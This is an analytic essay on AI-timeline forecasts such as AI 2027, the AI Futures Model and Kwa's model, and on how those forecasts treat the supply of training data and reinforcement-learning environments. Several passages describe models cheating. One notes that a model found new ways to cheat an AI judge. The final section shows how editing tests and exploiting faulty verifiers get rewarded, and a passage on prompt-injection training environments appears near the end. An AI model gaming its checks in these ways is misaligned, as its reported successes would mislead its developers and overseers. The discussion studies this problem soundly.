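Jurkovic compared AI's best results on METR's tidy and messy tasks. Results on the messy tasks lagged those on the tidy ones by 15 months for short tasks and seven months for long ones. He also thought that reinforcement learning on easily checked tasks might carry over to other tasks, which would reduce the need for environments with subtler verifiers.

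FutureSearch's estimate is longer partly because AI relied heavily on automatic scores. In RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real work also involves many people whose preferences are unclear and keep changing.

The supply of training material does come up once in the reasoning, under a different gap, engineering complexity. The FutureSearch forecasters wrote, in explaining their 11-month estimate for that gap, that if training requires synthetic data, generating it for such large projects "could be a huge challenge". This may have raised their estimate, but the simulation uses only the resulting number. It therefore can't shorten the gap when AI gets better at making data, or lengthen it when developers run out of people to build environments.

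The second method does include schedules for other inputs. It halves the growth of computation from 2029, and it slows human-driven progress from about 2028 because companies can't keep expanding their research staff so fast. Lifland's update in May 2025 revised both schedules and made five other changes, none of them about data.

### Data generation in the compute and takeoff forecasts

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does include data generation among the uses of a company's processors. It projects that the leading company's computation will grow 40-fold by December 2027, while the company shifts computation from pretraining and outside customers to post-training, synthetic data and its own research. A chart in *AI 2027* shows data generation as a separate part of OpenBrain's computation in both 2024 and 2027. If the datacenters of March 2027 are all of similar size, OpenBrain uses about 1.5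 times as much computation to generate data as to update the model.

The compute forecast's share for data covers the computation used to run models that produce data. It leaves out designing tasks and checking verifiers, which may need little computation but a great deal of expert time. The share for data is also not an input to the superhuman coder's predicted date. The timelines supplement defines that milestone using a different share from the compute forecast, the roughly 5% of a company's computation that would run its coding agents.

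AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes that training compute stops growing. For each later milestone, it estimates how long people would need to get there through software progress alone. It then works out how much AI would shorten that time, using an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. On AXRP, Lifland gave a rough example from memory. If people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and the superhuman coder speeds up progress fivefold, then the step takes

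3 / 5 = 0.6 years.

The three years would have to include the time people need to build any environments for teaching research taste. Dividing the whole period by five therefore assumes that AI speeds up environment building as much as everything else. Suppose one of the three years is work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for people to finish long projects that the company is recording. The step would then take 1 + 2/5 = 1.4 years, more than twice the 0.6 years that the original division gives. The takeoff method doesn't separate work that AI can speed up from work that it can't, so it would give the same answer whatever the proportions were.

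Lifland said that the human-only times were rougher than the multipliers, for which the team had surveys. He thought the times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Estimating the environments needed for each milestone would at least give forecasters something concrete to ask about.

### Are records of long projects missing?

Critics of AI 2027 have argued that the data needed to train a superhuman coder doesn't exist. It would have to work on projects for months and keep track of code, experimental results, papers and feedback. Even heavily summarized, this material might come to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and models become less accurate as their inputs grow. The critics say that to learn to use so much material, a model needs records of entire projects, including failed attempts and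 the responses to them. Almost no such records are public. Models can't write realistic ones because they can't yet do the work, so companies would have to pay people to produce them. The critics estimate that this could delay the superhuman coder by a few years to several decades.

This objection applies more directly to the story than to the calculations. In the story, OpenBrain relies on synthetic data, but the timelines supplement relies on the time-horizon trend, so a shortage of records would change its dates only if it slowed that trend. There was little sign of a slowdown by the time of Lifland's interview. He and the host, Daniel Filan, who then worked at METR, estimated the time horizon for a 50% success rate to be about 14 hours, up from perhaps two hours a year earlier. That is still far below six months, and the shortage might begin at a horizon between the two.

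The difficulty with long inputs may be temporary. According to Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference*, the amount of text that models can take in has been growing 30-fold a year. Epoch AI expects longer inputs to help generate good training environments too. But a model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well, and Epoch AI warns that longer training runs slow research and need much more hardware.

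The claim that models need records of whole projects is weaker, because reinforcement learning doesn't require them. A model can learn from the weekday bug without a record of how the maintainer found it. For a six-month project, developers would still need a realistic starting point, a verifier for the final result and a model that succeeds at least occasionally. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, so each attempt would take a model working 30 times as fast as a person about 33 hours, compared with a median of 12 minutes in Reflection's training run. The critics' worry about scarce records therefore applies better to environments for long tasks.

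How many long environments developers need depends on whether skill at shorter tasks carries over to longer ones. The critics compare the problem to learning to write paragraphs from three-word phrases. Lifland's intuition is the opposite. He argued on AXRP that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because planning and correcting mistakes help at every length, though he admitted he had trouble stating this rigorously. If he is right, a modest number of long environments could be enough and his 10% probability for a slowing trend is reasonable, but if the critics are right, that probability should be much higher.

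In AI 2027, developers produce synthetic data through amplification. A model that usually fails at a long task may sometimes succeed with more time or more copies of itself, and developers can train on the successes. This answers the objection that models can't demonstrate work beyond their ability, provided that a verifier can recognize a success.

In other replies, members of the AI 2027 team have said that money can also buy expert human data, and that AI becomes far more data-efficient over the course of 2027, needing fewer examples to learn a skill. But in the story, AI starts that year about as data-efficient as it was in 2025 and surpasses people only towards the end of the year. The improvement comes too late to explain a superhuman coder in March, although it could ease a shortage during takeoff.

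The critics' figure of 20,000 paid workers matches the scenario's footnote and allows a rough estimate of the delay. At 2,000 hours each, the workers record 40 million hours a year, enough for 40,000 projects of 1,000 hours. If training needs records of 10,000 such projects, the workers can produce them all at the same time, but this still takes six months because each project does. For OpenBrain to use the records in January 2027, the projects would have to begin by July 2026. If training needs a million records, the same workforce would take 25 years and cost $100 billion. Ten times as many workers would take two and a half years, at an annual cost equal to OpenBrain's total spending on computation in 2026.

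The range of possible delays is wide mainly because nobody knows how many records are needed. The critics used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the unknowns and collects the resulting delays. This method combines guesses about the number of records, their quality and the usefulness of companies' existing files, but it doesn't make those guesses more accurate.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the claim that AI would need millions of records of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping its acceleration. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* is more pessimistic about work that depends on unwritten knowledge. It argues that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers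 would still probably need months of recordings just to begin.

It is easier to train AI for coding than for chipmaking, because programmers already record their changes in detail and tests can check much of the result. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to delay the superhuman coder than the later milestones, which require research taste and then expertise in nearly every other field.

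## Data progress tied to software progress: the AI Futures Model

AI 2027's supplements forecast the superhuman coder and the takeoff in separate calculations, while the AI Futures Model covers both with a single set of equations. When the AI Futures Project introduced the model, it warned that METR's trend could bend downwards once growth slows in the inputs to AI progress, including computation, labor and data. The model contains projections for computation and labor but not for data.

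### From programmers to effective compute

The calculation is a loop, and coding is a convenient place to enter it. The model divides an AI company's programming into a continuous range of tasks, some much harder to automate than others. The labor that goes into task i is

G_i = H_i + η_i · A_i

where H_i is human labor, A_i is the computation that runs AI coders on the task, and η_i is how much work they do per unit of computation. η_i is zero until effective compute passes the threshold for that task, and then it rises. Total coding labor is

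L = (∫ G_i^(−2) di)^(−1/2)

taken over all the tasks. The exponent of −2 makes the tasks strongly complementary. Suppose AI does half of them at negligible cost. The programmers move to the other half, where each task now gets twice as much labor as before, and L rises to (0.5 × 2^(−2))^(−1/2), or about 2.8 times its old value. By default the model then takes the square root, because adding workers in parallel has diminishing returns, and the useful gain is about 1.7-fold.

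Experiments need processors as well as code. Experiment throughput, X, combines the two:

X = [w · K^ρ + (1 − w) · N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

N is the square root of coding labor, K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and w sets their relative weight. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, a company with unlimited coders would speed up its research by only a finite factor. The developers are very unsure of that factor, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200.

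Research taste, T, determines how much the company learns from its experiments. A median researcher has a taste of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand researcher 3.7. The taste of AI rises with effective compute, AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, and T is the average across the company. The rest of the loop takes three short equations:

RE = T · X

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · RE

E = C · S

RE is research effort, S is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is effective compute. Dividing the second equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, RE · S^(−β), so β measures how quickly further gains become harder. Lifland's median settings from December 2025 imply a β of about 0.315. At that value, after software efficiency rises tenfold, the same research effort makes it grow about half as fast. The new E then determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its taste is, and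 the loop repeats.

AI therefore does research in this model, which it can't do in GATE. But the model accounts for environments even less than GATE does. Under a generous reading of GATE's documentation, purchases of environments can count as research spending. In the AI Futures Model, software efficiency depends only on coding labor, experiment compute and taste, so buying $1 billion worth of tasks from outside vendors doesn't raise it. A company's own engineers may build environments, which is partly programming, but the model uses coding labor only to implement experiments.

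### How a trend becomes a requirement

The original version of the model uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It first simulates research by people alone to estimate effective compute at each AI model's release date. Pairing those estimates with the measured horizons gives a curve of horizon against effective compute. The forecasters extend the curve to the 80%-reliability horizon they think an Automated Coder needs and read off the effective compute required. In the winter of 2025–26, Kokotajlo's median for that horizon was three years and Lifland's was about 125 years.

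Past work on environments enters this procedure at two points. One is the definition of effective compute, which takes today's training process, including its environments, as the baseline. Better environments therefore count as a gain in software efficiency.

The time-horizon curve also reflects work on environments, since the models that METR measured had trained on a growing stock of them. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump to an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps.

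The curve can mislead if the estimates of effective compute miss part of what environments contributed. This is likely, because the estimates capture post-training poorly. Suppose effective compute rises tenfold while the horizon doubles three times, and one of those doublings came from a one-time expansion in the supply of environments that the estimates missed. A forecaster who extends the curve will conclude that another 12 doublings require a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Without another such expansion, each tenfold increase brings only two doublings, so 12 doublings require a million-fold increase.

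The developers found and fixed a similar error in August 2026. Their procedure had assumed that people alone produced the current rate of progress, but AI was already contributing. Effective compute was therefore growing faster than they had assumed, and each doubling of the horizon took more of it, so the predicted dates were too early. They could correct this because the model has a variable for AI's contribution to research, but it has no variable for the contribution of environments.

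### One rate for algorithms and data

The model's assumption that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress can be written as an equation, although the developers don't do so. Let software efficiency be the product of two parts,

S = A · D

where A is the efficiency that comes from algorithms and D the efficiency that comes from data, environments included. If D always grows k times as fast as A, then S grows (1 + k) times as fast as A, and the model can follow S without ever mentioning D.

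The assumption matters when the pace of research changes. If AI speeds up research tenfold, D must also grow ten times as fast, so environment builders must deliver in about five weeks the improvement that used to take them a year. Even ten times as many tasks might not be enough, because D measures how much the data helps, and each additional task of a familiar kind helps less.

Human builders can't keep up with that, so AI has to build most of the environments. The model therefore assumes that environment building becomes automated at the same rate as the rest of research. It has no separate parameters for environment building, so a user who thinks AI will be slow to learn it can't enter that view. Other skills do have their own parameters. Each coding task has a threshold that effective compute must pass before AI can do it, and research taste has a starting level and a slope.

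The assumption can also understate data progress. If a shortage of experiment compute slows research on algorithms, the model slows data progress equally, even though the builders could carry on as before. Lifland wrote that data could hold progress back either more or less than the model implies.

### If most progress is data progress

How much this assumption matters depends on D's share of S. If Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress is data progress, D is the larger part. The experiment that crossed model designs with text collections supports this claim for pretraining, where text supplied about two-thirds of the improvement, measured in doublings. With that split, if AI sped up progress on designs tenfold but left progress on data unchanged, total progress would be only about four times as fast, whereas the AI Futures Model would make it ten times as fast.

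That figure is only an illustration, because software can filter web text quickly. Building environments might be easier or harder to speed up, and nobody has published a comparable division for reinforcement learning.

Millidge also moved his timeline slightly later. He compared the current effort to expert systems, earlier programs into which engineers wrote specialists' knowledge by hand. Companies now pay specialists to supply examples and environments for models to learn from. He reasoned that if frontier models need so much specially prepared material, they still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence must have, and that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

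The reply to this argument grants its premise but holds that data progress is still progress and can be part of a trend. AI companies have built a pipeline for finding economically valuable skills their models lack, building environments for those skills, and adding the environments to the next large training run. This pipeline could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learn as efficiently as people do. It might also speed up, because AI already does part of the work and because models improve at some tasks they never trained on, so each new skill may need fewer environments than the last. And if AI research accelerates enough, researchers may find better learning methods within a few years and no longer need so many environments.

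One objection to this reply is that a project is more than a bundle of tasks, so a model trained on thousands of separate tasks may still be unable to run a long project. The reply also lacks numbers. Testing it would require knowing how much it costs to cover every major occupation as thoroughly as mathematics and coding, how quickly that cost falls as AI takes over parts of the pipeline, and how far skills carry over to new tasks. A forecasting model with environments as a separate input would need the same three quantities. The AI Futures Model treats data progress as proportional to algorithmic progress, so it in effect assumes, as the reply does, that the pipeline speeds up along with research, and it sets that speedup to match algorithmic progress exactly.

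### Corrections made by hand

With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved this to mid-2032 in his overall forecast for two main reasons. The first was that the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. AI 2027's model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder while his own forecast was 2030, and he had come to think the later date looked better. The second was the model's lack of a data variable, at least in cases where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

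He didn't say how much of the year and a half came from each reason, but his guess that modeling data would lengthen timelines only "a bit" suggests that data accounts for the smaller part. His uncertainty was far larger than the adjustment. His overall forecast ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 (previously 2062) at the 90th.

The addition of experiment compute, which AI 2027's time-horizon method had left out, gives some idea of how much a missing input can change a forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 under the earlier method and in December 2031 under the new model. Adding experiment compute accounted for about one of the five years' difference. About two came from a weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone, one from slower growth in compute and staff, one from revised parameters, and none from data.

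For takeoff, Lifland adjusted the model's forecast in the opposite direction, toward a faster takeoff. He raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year from 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI might also speed up hardware design and production. Data wasn't among the main reasons he listed. In the model's median case, improvements in taste alone would not make progress accelerate, because each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter.

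Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 and widened the range on both sides. He regarded learning on the job and learning from few examples as the most plausible limitations of current AI, but wasn't sure that AI needs either to automate research. He thought much larger versions of existing systems might suffice if developers trained them on environments orders of magnitude more varied, many with tasks orders of magnitude longer. Quickly building new environments and training on them might make up for a model's inability to keep learning after release, and experience from all the deployed copies might make up for its need for many examples.

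On this view, AI's remaining progress depends on environments, yet the model has no variable for them. Reflection trained on nearly one million tasks. A hundred times as many, at the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain report for a typical task, would cost roughly $20 billion to $200 billion. Automated pipelines that mine code repositories are much cheaper per task, but most changes in a repository are small, and Kokotajlo's argument also requires long tasks. Either AI would have to do most of the building, or companies would have to spend far more on environments than they have so far.

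### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a smaller model from similar parts. It doesn't separate coding from research taste. Instead it follows f, the share of AI research work that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute increases and approaches 100% without reaching it. People concentrate on the work that remains, so effective labor grows by a factor of

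1 / (1 − f).

Research output is proportional to effective labor raised to one power and computation raised to another. Kwa put the exponent on labor between roughly 0.1 and 0.3, so even a large increase in labor has a modest effect.

Kwa was motivated partly by distrust of time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, changing the setting for how quickly successive doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR's data can't determine the right setting. Kwa suggested using coding uplift instead. An uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026, the median then shown on the AI Futures Project's website, corresponds to an f of 37.5%. If f was at most 20% a year earlier, then ln(f / (1 − f)), which rises steadily when f follows an S-shaped curve, gained at least about 0.88 during 2025. Reaching 95% would take another 3.5, or about four times that gain. Kwa inferred that dates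 as late as 2049 deserve less weight.

The result is sensitive to the starting figure. The website's 1.6 should have been 1.8, and at 1.8 fewer than three such gains are needed. Kwa's model also gave a very high probability that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040, though Kwa described his own overall view as more uncertain.

Kwa's model has no data input either, but environment building is easier to place in it because it is part of the work that f measures. Suppose building and checking environments makes up 5% of research work and AI automates everything else. Effective labor can then rise at most 20-fold. With an exponent of 0.2, research output rises only 1.8-fold for a given amount of computation. In the unmodified model, this limit is temporary because AI eventually automates the last 5% along the same curve as the rest.

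### The forecasts move earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 (slightly earlier than his December median) to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the fast trend in time horizons, and both forecasters lowered their estimates of its current doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

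On a constant trend starting from a one-hour horizon, Kokotajlo's two revisions would shorten the wait from 69 months to 44. About 16 of those 25 months come from the faster doubling time, the revision that depends on how companies have recently been training their models. Growth stayed fast, although in December Kokotajlo had expected it to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of training compute. This is some evidence that the supply of environments was not yet a serious limit. Using the faster rate in the forecast also means assuming that this supply will keep expanding.

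By August, the developers had come round to uplift. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they gave it more weight than either time horizons or revenue. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, which gives

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

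or about May 2028. The evidence for these inputs was thin. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low because of who had agreed to take part, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 had reported an average of 4.

All three methods gave similar dates, which gave the forecasters some encouragement. But their agreement doesn't test the treatment of data, because each method extends a trend from a period when companies were rapidly adding environments. Lifland repeated his paragraph on data verbatim. The AI Futures Project conceded, however, that a single number for training compute was becoming a doubtful way to describe what determines capability. It also began to simulate training runs explicitly, so that better software takes effect only after a company has trained a model with it. This change slows takeoff somewhat. It also fits how environments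 work, since they are of no use until a model trains on them.

Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in this update, worried that AI might lack the sound judgment and trustworthiness that companies need before they can hand over their coding. He noted that such problems had already reduced uplift, so the trend should include them. But if judgment is complementary to technical skill and improves more slowly, the trend will weaken once judgment becomes the limit. The same reasoning applies to environments if they become scarcer as tasks get longer. Partly because of unknowns like these, Halstead put the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, below the model's 70%.

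### November 2026

The next revision, which was much larger, followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

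*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Using several methods, the forecasters now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

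| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
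| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The four extrapolations rely on measures of research ability or automation, and data affects them only by helping produce the recent values. The last method keeps the existing model and its parameter distributions, including the proportional treatment of data, and discards simulated histories that don't fit METR's estimate. That treatment matters more than before because research accelerates sooner in the remaining runs, and the supply of environments has to accelerate with it. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 makes the date later, because it implies slower growth than is typical of runs that match only the November figure.

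METR's estimate is a weak test of the assumption. If data supplied two-thirds of progress, as text did in the pretraining experiment, and Anthropic's data work had not sped up at all, progress on algorithms would have to be about three times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. That is possible, but it seems more likely that data work sped up too. The total doesn't show by how much, or whether AI or a larger budget was responsible.

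Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questioned the speedup itself and withdrew much of an earlier endorsement of METR's findings. METR had not ruled out that Anthropic's experiment compute was growing faster than usual, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli also doubted the employees' reports, which reached 12-fold in October. Even a sevenfold speedup of each researcher would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli converted such answers into a labor speedup of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is probably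 higher, but not by much, which would mean that the forecasters filtered their model for the wrong histories.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns data. People who expect a long delay between a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI often argue that AI companies will struggle to collect data in fields outside AI research, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds because it covers only AI research. Tadepalli found such a bottleneck plausible but had not examined it closely. The AI Futures Model offers little evidence against it, since the developers call its conversion of research ability into general ability very rough. In the model, training material for law or medicine has to improve as fast as AI research does, although much of the knowledge needed to write the verifiers is held outside AI companies.

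## How much of the building AI already does

The AI Futures Model assumes that AI takes over environment building at the same pace as the rest of AI research. To replace that assumption with an estimate, a modeler would need to know what share of the building AI does now, how fast that share is rising, and how much AI's progress depends on new environments. The available evidence is indirect and comes from descriptions of automated pipelines, AI companies' broader measures of automated research, and people who build environments for a living.

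### Tasks from old repositories

In the pipelines that turn code repositories into tasks, AI already does most of the routine work, but it doesn't usually invent the problem. In a task built from a date library, for example, people wrote the library, the weekday bug, the fix and the test for 29 February long before an agent packed them into a container. AI's share of the building therefore looks much smaller if this earlier human work is included. AI companies get that work for free, but its supply is limited.

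Automation can expand the stock of tasks from a given set of candidates only until every candidate yields a working environment. KAT-Coder's developers raised their success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%, which gave them about 3.5 times as many working environments from the same candidates. Even a perfect agent would add only another 75%. ML-AutoResearch kept 555 of its 914 tasks, so it could gain at most 65% in the same way. Further growth has to come from new repositories or from AI that writes its own problems.

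Little human labor remains per task. Even if 50 people had worked full time for a year on Reflection's nearly one million tasks, they would have spent only about six minutes on each. But the company still needed people to revise the AI judge's rubric when the model found new ways to cheat. A timeline or takeoff model that measured automation by hours would put AI's share close to 100%, even though the work still depended on people.

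Experiments have found that coding performance improves predictably as developers add more tasks mined from repositories. This is encouraging for bug fixes but less informative about month-long projects.

### A month of office work, invented by AI

In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had AI invent the whole setting. They start with a persona, a few sentences about an imaginary person, such as a financial advisor who relies on forecasts from the investment company Vanguard. A language model expands the persona into a profile with a name, an employer, colleagues, current projects and habits, including how tidily she names her files. AI then plans her computer's folders, lists the files she would have accumulated over several years and records which ones derive from which. It creates source files first, so a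 spreadsheet of expected returns exists before the portfolio models that use it.

Next, one agent sets objectives that would take the computer's owner about a month and require several reports, spreadsheets or presentations. A second agent plays the owner. It searches the files, consults simulated colleagues and revises its work using their feedback. Ge and colleagues made 1,000 such computers and ran one simulation on each. The average run took more than eight hours and 2,000 turns. If a working month is 160 hours, the agent works up to 20 times as fast as a person.

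Human labor doesn't limit the number of simulations. The researchers have access to billions of personas and expect the method to scale to millions of computers, given enough computation. Working at once, 10,000 agents would finish a million eight-hour simulations in about 33 days. The 20,000 paid workers in AI 2027's footnote would need four years to record a million projects of that length.

Agents that drew on the results of the simulations performed significantly better on productivity tasks, both similar to the simulated ones and different from them. This counts against the claim that AI can't produce useful records of long projects until it can do them well. Ge and colleagues recommend the simulations as a basis for reinforcement learning, but that would also need reliable scores, which the records don't provide. A test can show whether the weekday bug is gone, but judging an 18-page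 outlook on capital markets takes financial expertise. Mistakes can also spread from file to file. If AI gets the expected returns wrong in the first spreadsheet, the portfolio models repeat the error, and a judge that only checks whether the files agree will miss it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Both companies have published figures on how much of their research AI does, but the main figures don't separate out environment building. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts coding agents' work into six phases, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI. One phase, "Build", covers both code and datasets. Environments presumably belong there, since they are part software and part data, but OpenAI's discussion gives no separate figure for them. It highlights growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, and notes that high-level planning is still a minimal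 part of what agents write.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. From August to mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for building environments could be inside or outside that range.

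AI's share of the work probably also varies within environment building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research, and environment building needs both. Staff at OpenAI say that agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure, which resembles getting old code to install. Deciding what a verifier should reward takes research judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still find agents weak at such judgment and complain of "AI slop".

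One of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the company's own index of automated research. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages in July 2026 and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude, its AI model, investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely on its own.

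These totals only loosely limit the figure for environments. If environment building were 5% of Anthropic's research and development, Claude could lead all of it or have no part in it. If it were 15%, Claude would have to at least collaborate on more than a third of it, because less than 10% of all the work falls below that level.

The figures also suggest very different rates of progress in automation. The last column of this table extends each measure along an S-shaped curve like Kwa's.

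| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Would reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | By about March 2027 |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Mid-2028 |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | Mid-2028 |

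The gap of more than a year arises partly because Anthropic rates all its research work, while OpenAI counts only the work its researchers choose to give to agents. That selection changed during the year, so OpenAI warns, according to EconoTimes, that the figures don't isolate improvements in capability. On these curves, the longer tasks would reach 95% slightly before the shorter ones, which makes little sense as a forecast of ability, and two data points can't support a precise date in any case. But a modeler who took a growth rate for environment building from one company instead of the other would reach a very different conclusion about how long a shortage could last.

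Spending on agents is growing faster than either measure. Emberson estimates this spending at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The estimate covers all kinds of agent work, and part of the rise comes from researchers switching to more expensive models.

A cruder estimate of AI's share compares what companies spend on data made by people with what they spend on computation to generate data. AI companies together spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to Transformer, and some people guess that data generation uses around 20% of a company's computation. At that share, OpenAI alone would spend $3.8 billion on generating data in 2026, out of the $19 billion projected for its research computation. Measured by spending, AI may therefore already do a large part of the work of producing training data. However, much of that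 data is ordinary text, and spending on generating it is weak evidence of who designed the tasks or checked the verifiers.

### Experts in short supply

Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement learning environments for several frontier AI companies. Peter McIntyre, who runs the company, told Transformer that human expertise severely limits this work. Some of its environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or email. Designing these tasks takes expert red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and he said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

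McIntyre said that this could eventually change, but that for now, "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". Recording experts as they work would not easily solve the shortage, because the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a similar shortage of data would make an intelligence explosion slow.

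The head of an environment company has a commercial reason to stress how hard its product is to make. But the people Barber and Denain interviewed, who included buyers as well as sellers, also said quality was hard to maintain while expanding. Those interviews are from an earlier period, and neither source measures how much of an expert's work AI could take over today.

Prompt injection may also be easier to automate than McIntyre's account suggests, because an attack that is hard to invent can still be simple to check. If the task hides a password on a computer, the verifier only has to check whether the model sends it to the attacker. An AI that is reasonably good at attacking could try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that succeed. In finance, by contrast, AI can already draft a plausible month of work for an advisor, but an expert is needed to judge the result. Hiring more experts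 and improving AI would relieve different shortages at different times, so a single automation date for all environments would be a poor approximation.

Evaluators have also run short of long tasks. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR as calling this "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. Evaluators need far fewer tasks than developers need for training, though they must also compare them with human work. If even this small supply doesn't keep up with the models, the time-horizon trend that several forecasts use becomes harder to extend.

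METR's assessment of Anthropic provides some evidence against a general shortage of environments. It referred to "no foreseeable bottlenecks", a phrase Davidson (2026) cites in *Updates from METR report* when discussing whether research can keep accelerating. The phrase isn't specific to environments, but a serious shortage of them would be an obvious bottleneck. It concerns AI research at one company, where staff have the relevant expertise, so it is much weaker evidence about law or medicine.

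### Why a count of tasks can mislead

Rushed work can do more harm than the word "slop" implies, because the usual method of choosing tasks favors some kinds of faulty verifier. Suppose AI writes 10,000 difficult tasks, and 1,000 of them have verifiers that accept a shortcut. The developer keeps only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds. The model succeeds often enough to pass this filter on 5% of the 9,000 sound tasks and, by using the shortcut, on 60% of the faulty ones. The training set then contains 450 sound tasks and 600 faulty ones. The faulty share has risen from a tenth to more than half, because a pass rate doesn't distinguish real solutions from shortcuts.

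Training then rewards both proper solutions and shortcuts. If 4 of 64 attempts at a faulty task do the work properly and 12 use the shortcut, all 16 receive the same advantage, so three-quarters of the attempts that the update reinforces are cheats. Some tricks, such as editing the tests, work on many tasks, so the habit can spread to tasks whose verifiers are only slightly flawed. If each faulty task cancels half the benefit of a sound one, the 1,050 tasks in the training set provide the same net benefit as 150 sound ones.

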